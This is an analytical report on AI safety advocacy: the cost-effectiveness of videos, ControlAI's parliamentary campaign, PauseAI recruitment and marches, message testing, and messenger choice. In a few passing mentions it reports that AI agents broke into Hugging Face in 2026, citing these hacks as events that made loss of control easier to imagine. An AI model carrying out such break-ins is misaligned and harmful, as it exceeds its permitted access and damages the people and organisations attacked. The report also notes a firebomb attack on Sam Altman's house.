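A bigger problem is that a hit film can't be bought the way an $8 million Super Bowl advertisement can. 80,000 Hours had expected 15,000 to 50,000 views for its first film. Even at 50,000 views, with the same average watch time, the film would have delivered fewer than 4 viewer-minutes per dollar, about half as many as the Super Bowl advertisement. Its second film, on "MechaHitler", delivered about 145 viewer-minutes per dollar, roughly a quarter as many as the first.

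The estimate covers channels that already had some audience and leaves out creators who tried and gave up. Abramovitch acknowledged that he had measured the average return on past spending, but that a funder needs to know what the next dollar will buy.

### The creators object

Several creators disputed their numbers. Michaël Trazzi, who makes podcasts, documentaries and TikTok clips about AI, said the score for his TikTok clips should be 389 per dollar, not 18. He argued that the estimate understated the time people spent watching about tenfold and put his costs at $24,000, when he had worked only four weeks on a grant of $2,000 a week.

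Abramovitch defended the cost estimate, saying that Trazzi had posted for 13 weeks, paid or not, which came to $26,000 at Trazzi's own rate. He also said he had asked Trazzi for viewing time but received only views. Trazzi then supplied a total of 4.15 million minutes, or 160 minutes per dollar at that cost. The published figure was therefore too low by a factor of nine, even using Abramovitch's costs.

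Robert Miles said the estimate had also understated his value for money, by at least twelvefold, because it overstated his funding about threefold and left out his popular videos for another channel, Computerphile. Other errors made channels look better than they were. The estimate assumed that people watched 33% of a video unless the creator supplied better data, but viewers watched only 12% of Trazzi's most popular podcasts. It also counted all 17 million views of the Future of Life Institute's channel as views of the institute's podcast. Trazzi put the podcast's views at about 1 million.

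He also pointed out that some podcasts buy views through advertising. A video with 20,000 views and 50 likes has 20 to 40 times fewer likes than expected if people had found it on their own. Abramovitch replied that the formula already counts advertising as a cost, and that ads work badly for videos nobody wants to watch. That is a fair answer on cost, but a bought view is probably worth less than one from a person who chose the video, and the audience score would have to reflect that.

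The quality scores are harder to correct because no data could settle them. Miles's audience got 12, the highest score that creators mentioned in the dispute. Abramovitch had asked about 50 people, mostly around San Francisco's AI safety scene, to name AI safety YouTubers, and all of them named Miles. Three said they worked in the field because of him. But people already in that scene are the ones his videos influenced, so the survey couldn't show how typical they were of his audience.

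Trazzi's clips got an overall quality score of 0.1. He first proposed 2.0, then halved it to 1.0 after a reader doubted that people scrolling through TikTok absorb much. The score of 0.1 reduces his 160 viewer-minutes per dollar to 16, fewer than Abramovitch and Chen gave the Super Bowl. His own score of 1.0 leaves the figure at 160, in the range of the good channels. A funder deciding whether to pay for short clips would therefore rely almost entirely on someone's guess about their quality.

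Abramovitch and Chen invited readers to change the scores, and Abramovitch wrote that the estimate shouldn't cause large shifts in funding. The estimate has still been useful for fundraising. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* pitches a paid three-month programme for twenty people on the claim that a dollar buys about 120 viewer-minutes, which it calls "attention arbitrage". There has been little follow-up research. In April 2026, Chen wrote in the forum discussion *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* that Manifund had no other such analyses in the pipeline. Another participant suggested this was because the big funders gain little from publishing their reasoning and risk criticism by doing so.

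### Minutes are not actions

Even an exact count of viewer-minutes would not show how much a minute of viewing is worth. 80,000 Hours guesses that an hour spent watching its videos is worth between 1/3 and 1/300 of an hour spent reading its website. The film cost 11 cents per hour watched, so by that guess the equivalent of an hour's reading cost between 33 cents and $33.

Trazzi took the objection further in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (2025). If funders want people to act, he argued, they should count actions. In May 2025, the small YouTube channel Siliconversations released a video about how quickly viewers could email their representatives with a tool made by ControlAI, which lobbies for a ban on superintelligence. The video led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one email for every 40 views. A polished video that ControlAI made with the channel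 Rational Animations had 1.4 million views but produced many fewer emails, according to people Trazzi spoke to. He thinks the small channel got more emails because it spent the whole video on one request.

Abramovitch agreed that the real goals were career changes, protests and letters to governments. But he defended minutes watched as a proxy for engagement, and asked when anyone had last acted because of a video shorter than a minute. He would rather have 5 or 6 million people watch for an hour than 100 million watch for two minutes. Critics replied that the first minute of a new idea matters far more than the hundredth, which would mean the formula overrates long podcasts.

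Trazzi acknowledged a weakness in his own measure. Counting emails would miss the influence of videos that may lead to a career change only after years of watching. The measure also treats every action as equally useful, but the 2,000 emails matter only if they influenced a lawmaker.

### Emails and briefings in Parliament

ControlAI's British campaign offers a rare chance to check whether attention leads to action. Since December 2024 its staff have asked parliamentarians to sign a statement on superintelligence. By 5 May 2026, 125 had signed, 93 of them at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. Its UK subscribers, about a quarter of a mailing list of more than 200,000, had sent over 10,000 emails. ControlAI credits those emails with 5 to 10 of the signatures, or about one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails.

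Most of the rest came from direct contact. About three policy advisers held more than 160 meetings, and nearly half of the politicians who hadn't already backed the campaign signed after a meeting. The emails may have contributed more than their share of signatures suggests, since a politician who has received thirty emails has a reason to accept a meeting. They also required little from the people who sent them. The greater expense was building the mailing list, which the estimate of 5 to 10 doesn't include.

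Two members of a volunteer network that works with ControlAI published an evaluation of this campaign in 2026. They compared it with eight other British campaigns and concluded that it was among the fastest and most efficient in recent history. The table shows four of the nine, with yearly rates calculated from their totals.

| Campaign | Parliamentary supporters | Time | Supporters a year | Staff working on Parliament |
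|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 | 16 months | 94 | About 3 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 246 | 5.5 years | 45 | 1–2 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on the EU | 87 | 12 months | 87 | 3–5 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 | 10–20 |

ControlAI did well, especially given that few politicians had heard of superintelligence when its campaign began. But Zero Hour won about as many supporters per member of parliamentary staff, and the Big Ask was faster overall and ended in the Climate Change Act. The signatures also represent different commitments, because politicians backed the Big Ask by signing a motion that committed them to very little, while Zero Hour asked them to support a particular bill.

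The ControlAI statement is milder than the group's aims. It notes that scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, adds that superintelligent systems would compromise security, and asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation. A politician could sign it without supporting a ban on superintelligence or believing that extinction is likely.

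The evaluators disclosed that ControlAI staff had helped found their network and that ControlAI had commented on a draft. ControlAI also supplied their data on the campaign. They measured staff rather than money, so they had no cost figure to support their claim that more funding would be highly cost-effective. Besides signatures, they list as results two debates in the House of Lords and an amendment that would let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs co-sponsored the amendment, which the Commons had not yet considered when the evaluation appeared.

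### Volunteers and marches

A much larger test of whether coverage leads to action came in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon's post about leaving Anthropic drew more than 170 million views within about a week, according to Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate*. That month, a record number of people volunteered for PauseAI, a confederation of groups in 17 countries that wants to halt the development of the most advanced AI. Sign-ups had doubled to about 100 a week after the Hugging Face break-in and reached 681 in the week of Coxon's warning, according to a Guardian report that the Argentine site Formosa Deportiva reposted as *Pull the plug*.

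The jump in sign-ups is the clearest sign that coverage moved people to act, because it came in the same week as the news. However, PauseAI supplied the figures, and people who sign up may not take part. PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, said many existing volunteers had decided to give much more of their time.

| Audience | Action | Actions per million | Who supplied the count |
|---|---|---|---|
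| ControlAI's UK mailing list, about 50,000 people | Over 10,000 emails | About 200,000 | ControlAI |
| Siliconversations video, at most 80,000 views | Over 2,000 emails | At least 25,000 | Trazzi |
| ControlAI and Rational Animations video, 1.4 million views | Fewer emails than that | Under 1,500 | Trazzi, partly from ControlAI staff |
| Coxon's post, 170 million views | About 580 more PauseAI sign-ups than in the weeks before | About 3 | PauseAI |

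The last row understates what Coxon's post achieved, since he hadn't asked people to join anything and they could act in many ways besides joining PauseAI. Still, the rates fall steeply as the audience gets larger and less committed. Mailing list subscribers have already agreed to hear from a campaign, and one subscriber may have sent several of the emails.

Marches grew more visibly before September than after it. PauseAI's London protest in the summer of 2025 drew a few dozen people. In February 2026 about 300 marched at the peak, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, and the organisers counted 500 over the whole day. A protest outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco in March drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* reported that "hundreds" marched in November, which could be more or fewer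 than in February but is not a sevenfold increase like the one in weekly sign-ups.

Some people did go from following the news to protesting. Emma, a 28-year-old bartender, joined the British group Pull the Plug after a summer of growing alarm about the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation, then helped disrupt a dinner where an Nvidia executive was speaking. The group has about 300 members, while another member's outburst at a London conference got 153,000 likes on Instagram.

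Action can also take forms campaigners don't want. In April 2026 police arrested a 20-year-old man after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, he had written about existential risk and reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack. One case isn't enough to show that coverage or campaigning causes violence, but counting only emails and sign-ups would leave out the attack.

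### Money

Donations after September show more about wealthy donors than about the public. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that the main pro-industry super PAC had received no new donations between July and September. Meanwhile, the Guardrails Alliance, which supports AI safety, announced $1.65 million in new donations, and Public First, which Anthropic backs, gave another $3 million to a group supporting Scott Wiener, a Californian politician who has long worked on AI safety. Hashim and Irwin write for Transformer, whose main funder, Coefficient Giving, also pays for AI safety work, but the filings they cite are public records.

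Most of that quarter came before Coxon's warning, so the warning can't explain the whole change. Hashim thinks the super PAC also alienated donors with partisan moves and underestimated how much its founders would anger their own staff. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, withdrew a planned $25 million after a backlash from employees, which Transformer's own reporting is said to have helped cause. If so, a newsletter with a specialist audience had more effect on the super PAC's funding than most videos with millions of views. The formula's audience score is meant to capture cases like this, but nobody could have guessed the right score beforehand.

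None of this shows whether ordinary people gave money after reading about Coxon. In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, Vael Gates (2026), who used to organise grassroots campaigns on AI, wrote on 25 November that such groups remained "very underfunded" compared with the rest of the field. Gates was appealing for donations, and most of the groups in the article wrote their own descriptions, which nobody verified. The largest sums depend on stock-market listings rather than public concern. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) put the next wave of philanthropic money at $40 billion a year and wrote that it was waiting on two listings.

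### Careers

The evidence on career changes is a handful of stories. Besides the three people who credited Robert Miles, there is Robert O'Callahan, who resigned from Google in the weeks after Coxon left Anthropic. thezvi's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* quotes him as saying that his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper, and that AI was already progressing too fast. He didn't say that coverage had changed his mind, and he presumably knew more about AI than he could have learned from any news story.

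Whether videos are worth the money could depend on a rate of career change too small to notice. If one viewer in a million changes career because of the *AI 2027* film, its 8.9 million views produced about nine career changes at $14,000 each. If the rate is one in 20 million, the film probably produced none. Abramovitch thinks people usually need one to three years of engagement before making a large career shift, so any effect of September 2026 may not show up until 2027 or later. 80,000 Hours is well placed to look for such effects because it advises people on careers and could ask them what first interested them in AI.

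### Votes and laws

Signing a petition is a smaller step than voting, but petition campaigns are also hard to assess. In October the Center for AI Safety supported a campaign in which creators asked their followers to sign a call for an internationally agreed slowdown. Its press release gives the creators' combined subscriber count (more than 300 million) but not the number of people who signed.

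Election results are even harder to interpret. The super PAC Leading the Future spent $8.2 million opposing Alex Bores in a New York congressional race, and he lost. But the winner, Micah Lasher, later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, which was not the policy the super PAC wanted. Nobody can tell from the votes what the district thought about AI.

80,000 Hours' *Feel powerless about AI risk?* argues that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already want AI developed more carefully, but that the issue isn't yet extremely important to them. It argues that stopping a race to superintelligence would require AI risk to be the country's top priority, or perhaps its second or third. Public opinion matters because politicians fear being blamed for a disaster they had been warned about, so the article urges readers to talk to friends and colleagues about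 their concerns. In September lawmakers became more attentive in response to the news, although AI was still far from a top priority for voters and lawmakers couldn't yet know whether the news would affect any votes. Nate Soares, who used to struggle to get lawmakers' time, said a meeting he had planned with one representative in Washington grew until about six had come in with questions. According to thezvi, Soares's book had already persuaded Representative Greg Casar of the danger.

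Meetings may not lead to laws soon. The House began a seven-week recess soon after Coxon resigned, and Understanding AI judged it unlikely that any AI legislation would pass before the new year.

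## Which messages and messengers serve advocates, and which backfire?

Warnings about concrete harms such as lost jobs do better in message tests than warnings of human extinction. Talking plainly about extinction may still work better for winning over lawmakers and finding committed activists. Researchers know much less about messengers, and they have measured few of the ways a campaign could backfire.

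### The dispute over the first sentence

AI safety advocates mostly agree about the danger but disagree about what to tell people first. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and ControlAI have good reason to open with extinction, because they want governments to ban superintelligence. A parent's worry about chatbots can justify a law on chatbots, but not that ban. Stating the extinction concern from the start also protects a campaign from the charge of bait-and-switch, which critics have already made against effective altruism (EA).

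Trippenbach and colleagues think this opening drives most people away for three psychological reasons. Reminders of death make people defensive, so they dismiss the message. People underestimate exponential growth, so a story about AI rapidly improving itself feels unrealistic. And people engage most with dangers they can connect to their own lives.

All three reasons come from research on other subjects. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, did move the public, and the researchers argue this was because viewers knew the pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. By that logic, the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 should also have made loss of control easier to imagine.

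In the 2026 forum post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a technology founder argues for opening with concrete harms. The founder wants work on catastrophic risk to continue and praises ControlAI's success with parliamentarians. The post is about messages to the wider public, whose pressure could keep safeguards in place after industry lobbyists start to weaken them.

### What the message tests measured

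The founder relies mainly on a randomised trial by the Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements. The Lab describes the trial in ZNetwork's *The data center fight is going global*. Trippenbach and colleagues ran a different kind of test in the United States a few months earlier.

| | American test (Trippenbach and colleagues) | British trial (Social Change Lab) |
|---|---|---|
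| People | 1,063 | 3,467 |
| When | October 2025 | Published March 2026 |
| Task | Pick the most and least compelling of four messages, 15 times | Read about a harm, then report willingness to act |
| Best result | Jobs, then children | Environment (100 out of 100) |
| Jobs | First of six themes | 58 |
| Extinction | Last of six themes | 14, last of 11 arguments |

The American method makes respondents pick one of four messages. It ranks messages well because nobody can rate everything highly, but respondents who find all four weak must still pick one, so the ranking can't show whether the top message would lead anyone to act. In focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but often thought it was up to them to retrain, and seldom saw the problem as political.

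The British trial, whose design the Lab registered in advance, came closer to measuring action because it recorded signatures on a real petition for AI regulation. Over a quarter of participants signed, but that figure covers the whole sample, so it isn't evidence for any one message. The best argument scored exactly 100, so the index probably rates every argument relative to the best one. The extinction argument's score of 14 doesn't mean that it moved 14% of readers.

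Extinction messages came last in both tests, but the most effective messages differed, partly because the American test had no environmental ones. Both teams had some stake in the result. Two of the American researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to build public concern through everyday issues. *How to mobilize people on AI risk experimental message testing*, the Lab's appeal on Manifund for money to run its trial, lists the Climate Emergency Fund among the Lab's recent donors. That fund has moved more than a third of its 2026 grants to groups organising around data centres and AI. Registering the trial in advance made the result harder to bias, but an independent team should repeat it.

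The results of both tests are also averages, and a campaign looking for activists needs only a small minority. An extinction message could bore most people and still be the best way to find that minority. In the American test, the extinction message ranked worst or second worst for most groups but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Both tests took place before the hacks and warnings of 2026.

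### Data centres and September

The founder's most vivid evidence comes from local politics. About 300 people joined PauseAI's biggest protest, while a petition in one small Pennsylvania town collected over 1,800 signatures. The two numbers aren't comparable, because signing a petition is much easier than marching, but the petition did stop a data centre. According to the Lab, Seattle residents sent more than 96,000 emails before the city adopted a moratorium. A Gallup poll found that 71% of Americans would oppose a data centre in their area, compared with 53% for a nuclear power plant.

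But these campaigns are about water, noise and electricity bills. In Waging Nonviolence (2025), the Lab itself wrote that protests over particular AI harms "remain disparate and localized" and don't address the larger risks. Local fights do sometimes change national law, though in one Dutch case the change still concerned only data centres. After residents of Zeewolde, a town of about 22,000, resisted a huge Meta data centre, the Netherlands restricted such facilities to two sites.

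The founder answers that a narrow harm can lead to broad regulation. Britain's Online Safety Act followed the death of the teenager Molly Russell, whose father publicly blamed Instagram's algorithm, and it covers far more than the content that harmed her. Rules on testing and incident reporting might likewise start with chatbots for children and expand to the most powerful models. The founder calls this the least proven claim in the argument. A regulator that checks how a companion app treats teenagers would need new powers and very different expertise to judge whether a company could lose control of its next model.

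When Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger gave blunt warnings about extinction in September 2026, Wikipedia's article on existential risk from AI drew record numbers of readers. This is some evidence against Trippenbach and colleagues' suggestion that much of the population "may be constitutionally incapable of engaging with" the subject. A Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, covered in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, found that 69% of Americans had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. In the same poll, 55% thought slowing down would be good and 13% thought it would be bad.

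So the suggestion was too strong. But the surge followed real hacks, which gave the warning the concrete example Trippenbach and colleagues had said it lacked. Both camps can therefore cite September as evidence.

### Did concern about loss of control halve?

The founder also writes that the Seismic Foundation surveyed more than 10,000 people in five countries and found that concern about loss of control had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years, even as warnings multiplied. This trend would count heavily against extinction messages if it were real.

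There are good reasons to disregard this claimed fall. Seismic surveyed the five countries in June 2025, and a single survey can't show a two-year change, so the 67% presumably comes from an earlier one. The founder doesn't name an earlier survey or quote either question, so we can't tell whether both surveys used the same question. The press release for Seismic Foundation's report, *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), doesn't include the fall among the report's key findings. The strongest reason is that the Seismic employees who worked on the American message test wrote that November, with their co-authors, that concern about loss of control was "holding steady" at around 60%, citing Seismic's own report.

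A different question, or a different definition of "concerned", could easily produce a gap this large. In Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI*, a survey of 1,509 Americans in summer 2025, 85% were at least somewhat concerned, 58% were very or extremely concerned, and 31% were extremely concerned. Someone who compared one pollster's broad count with another's narrow one could report a collapse in concern when nobody had changed their mind.

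Researchers who have tracked opinion over several years have found the opposite trend. Rethink Priorities' *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence wave 2* reports that worry about AI's effects had been rising since 2023, though in early 2025 most American adults still worried only a little (37%) or not at all (19%).

Since December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise awareness of existential risks, has asked Americans to name three events that could cause human extinction within a century, without mentioning AI. The group's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that 7% named AI at first, 24% in December 2025 and 34% after the hacks of summer 2026. The samples were about 300 people from a paid research website, so the title's claim about the US public is too strong. The rise is better evidence than the level, because a jump from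 24% to 34% is larger than chance would usually produce in samples of that size.

Poll results in autumn 2026 ranged from 33% to Quinnipiac University's 73%, depending on the question. A figure like 36% falls within that range, but the polls don't support the claim that concern had collapsed.

### Whom people believe

Americans have little trust in the institutions that would normally reassure or warn them about AI. In the Pew survey that The Next Web covered, 67% didn't trust the government to regulate AI and 59% didn't trust companies to manage it responsibly. Gallup (2026) found that 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31%. But these surveys asked about regulating, managing and using AI, and someone who doesn't trust a company to regulate itself might still believe its warning. No published experiment seems to have compared the same warning from different messengers,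 so any ranking of messengers is partly guesswork.

Departing employees are probably advocates' strongest messengers. Coxon knew the industry from the inside and gave up shares to speak, which counts for more when people already distrust his former employer. This advantage is easily lost, because critics will look for anyone who helped him. His denial on Fox News that he had worked with third parties made him easy to attack. He would have lost little by saying that friends had advised him and reposted his message.

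Scientists are better at winning agreement than attention. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59% of Americans agreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction and 26% disagreed. The statement got a lot of press coverage, but Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low.

Matt Damon and Sheryl Crow may have brought the September warnings to people who avoid the news, but nobody has measured whether their involvement made anyone more likely to believe the warnings. The evidence on creators is better. The trial by Chmel's team found that mainly non-political creators persuaded people about as well as political ones, which suggests that an advocate should look for a trusted cook or comedian and let that person choose the words.

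Politicians can pass laws, but they bring their party's reputation, so a joint appearance like that of Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon in September helps advocates more than either man would alone. Clergy are the least studied messengers. Church groups have joined some of the fights over data centres, and the Social Change Lab thinks technology companies are much less prepared to answer them than the usual campaigners. That is an organiser's impression, but it makes sense because a minister is hard to dismiss as part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

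### How a campaign can backfire

Party polarisation is the danger that pollsters have measured best. In YouGov's polls, concern about AI ending humanity rose among liberals but not among conservatives. In the Politico poll that Blaze Media reported, 58% of respondents on the left and 44% on the right wanted a pause. Nobody has shown that campaigning caused the divide, but some messages split the parties more than others.

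| High risk from AI, October 2026 (The Pulse of NH) | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater economic inequality | 66% | 36% | 30 |
| Human extinction | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| People unable to make decisions without AI | 68% | 55% | 13 |

Majorities in both parties also saw a high risk of hacking, and job losses worried majorities across parties too. The founder hopes that AI's effect on inequality will cross party lines "in a way guns never could", but of the three risks in the table it divides the parties most. A concrete harm can therefore be more partisan than extinction. (In proportion the two gaps are similar, since Democrats were 1.8 times as likely as Republicans to see a high risk of inequality and 1.7 times as likely to see one of extinction.)

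Repeated warnings could wear people out, but so far this has not been shown. The fall from 67% to 36% would have been the best evidence for it. We can test it once attention to the September warnings has faded.

Researchers haven't measured fatalism about AI directly either. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises communicators to move away from stories of inevitable harms and to stress that people design, run and apply AI, so that the public can see how to influence it. The advice mainly concerns bias and social justice, but someone who warns of extinction could follow it by pointing out that a few companies are building these systems and that governments can stop them. The British trial gives the advice some support, because willingness to act was linked most closely to anger, not fear, and people are usually angry at someone who could have behaved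 differently.

Stoking anger is also risky, and the founder warns that it "can lead to the indefensible". Critics of AI risk warnings can point to the firebomb attack on Sam Altman's house, but nobody has measured whether alarm makes violence more likely. Campaigners can still reduce the risk without giving up much by condemning attacks at once, as PauseAI did, and by always giving angry people something lawful to do.

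The harm that failed predictions do to advocates can't be measured yet, but advocates control how exposed they are to it. Hubinger gave only a probability, so he won't be refuted if everyone is still alive in 2036, whereas anyone who had said that AI will kill us by 2030 would be embarrassed. Coverage that moved his date earlier has therefore created a prediction he never made, which critics can mock in 2031.

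Paid scripts have become public several times, and Sabine Hossenfelder turned one down in September. Nobody has polled viewers before and after such a revelation, so we don't know whether they lose trust in the creator, the sponsor or the cause. Creators exposed for taking money to praise American AI don't seem to have hurt the industry much, but its reputation was already poor. Groups that warn of catastrophe have more to lose, since their opponents already call the warnings a paid panic.

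The clearest measurement of a mixed effect comes from environmental activism. Boiled Frogs' *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* describes a randomised trial in which British people read an article about disruptive protests. Compared with the control group, more readers named the environment as a top problem, and slightly more supported environmental policies. But fewer agreed with "I see myself as an environmentalist", and their concern about climate change and intentions to act didn't measurably change. So coverage of a protest can increase support for a policy while making people less likely to identify with the movement, and a poll only about policy wouldn't detect that loss.

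### What should effective altruists call themselves?

Nobody has published a test of how the name "effective altruism" affects a message, so advocates have only indirect evidence for deciding whether to keep the name, drop it or present each cause on its own.

One argument for keeping the name "effective altruism" is that few people know it. Only 1–2% of Americans could explain EA in 2025, and most people who read a short description of it liked it. A shared name also helps recruits find one another. However, White House officials have far larger audiences than anyone in EA, and they are now giving many people their first description of it.

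Dropping the name would probably not help. Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, and critics had no trouble following its grants in 2026. Changing the name during a political attack would also look like an attempt to hide, which critics already allege.

The third option is more promising. People can want to prevent malaria without having a view on superintelligence, or fear superintelligence without having one on shrimp. Combining the causes can put off even sympathetic people. Nadav Brandes, the geneticist AFP met at an EA conference, now supports the work on AI but found it "a little bit off-putting" when AI first became a major EA cause. Another person at the conference said EA was based on values, not identity. If he is right, its members can promote their values without asking anyone to adopt the identity. The British protest trial suggests that it is harder to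 persuade people to adopt the identity than the values.

Separate causes need to be open about their shared funders. OpenAI's best argument against NBC's story was that it lacked a note about Tarbell's funding. An AI safety group funded by effective altruists can say so in one sentence on its website and then talk about AI. Advocates can keep using the name "effective altruism" with people who want the whole philosophy. Rethink Priorities could test this approach by showing people the same appeal from "an AI safety group", "an effective altruist group" or "an AI safety group funded by effective altruists".

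### Matching the message to the goal

For mass support, advocates should start with harms that worry both parties, such as hacking and job losses, and add that researchers fear worse from future systems. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments suggest that mentioning extinction won't make people care less about the other harms. The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) reports that more than eight in ten likely voters supported human oversight of AI, but they were choosing between pairs of opposing statements, and few people would pick the side against human oversight. Making voters care about AI as much as they care about prices is harder than getting them to agree, and a local harm seems more likely to do it than a distant one.

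Lawmakers are a different audience because advocates can meet them one at a time and answer their objections. This is how ControlAI got most of the signatures on its statement, which mentions extinction. Officials may also need less persuading than the public. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports that most respondents expected AI with roughly human-level general abilities within a few years. In the institute's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 61% of respondents put the chance of an AI catastrophe at or above the level that would make them reconsider pushing for American leadership. The institute finished that survey before the summer's hacks. Advocates who speak only vaguely about responsible AI would be telling such people less than they already believe.

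The best reason to state the extinction risk plainly is to attract recruits. A third of American adults, almost 90 million people, see a high risk of extinction, and a campaign that never mentions it gives them no reason to join that campaign over any other. In Kestin and Soares' Harvard polls, the people who had heard least about the arguments changed their views the most, though everyone there had chosen to attend. PauseAI could test whether mentioning extinction attracts more lasting recruits by randomly showing visitors to its sign-up page a message about either extinction or jobs, then counting how many from each group still come to meetings six months later.
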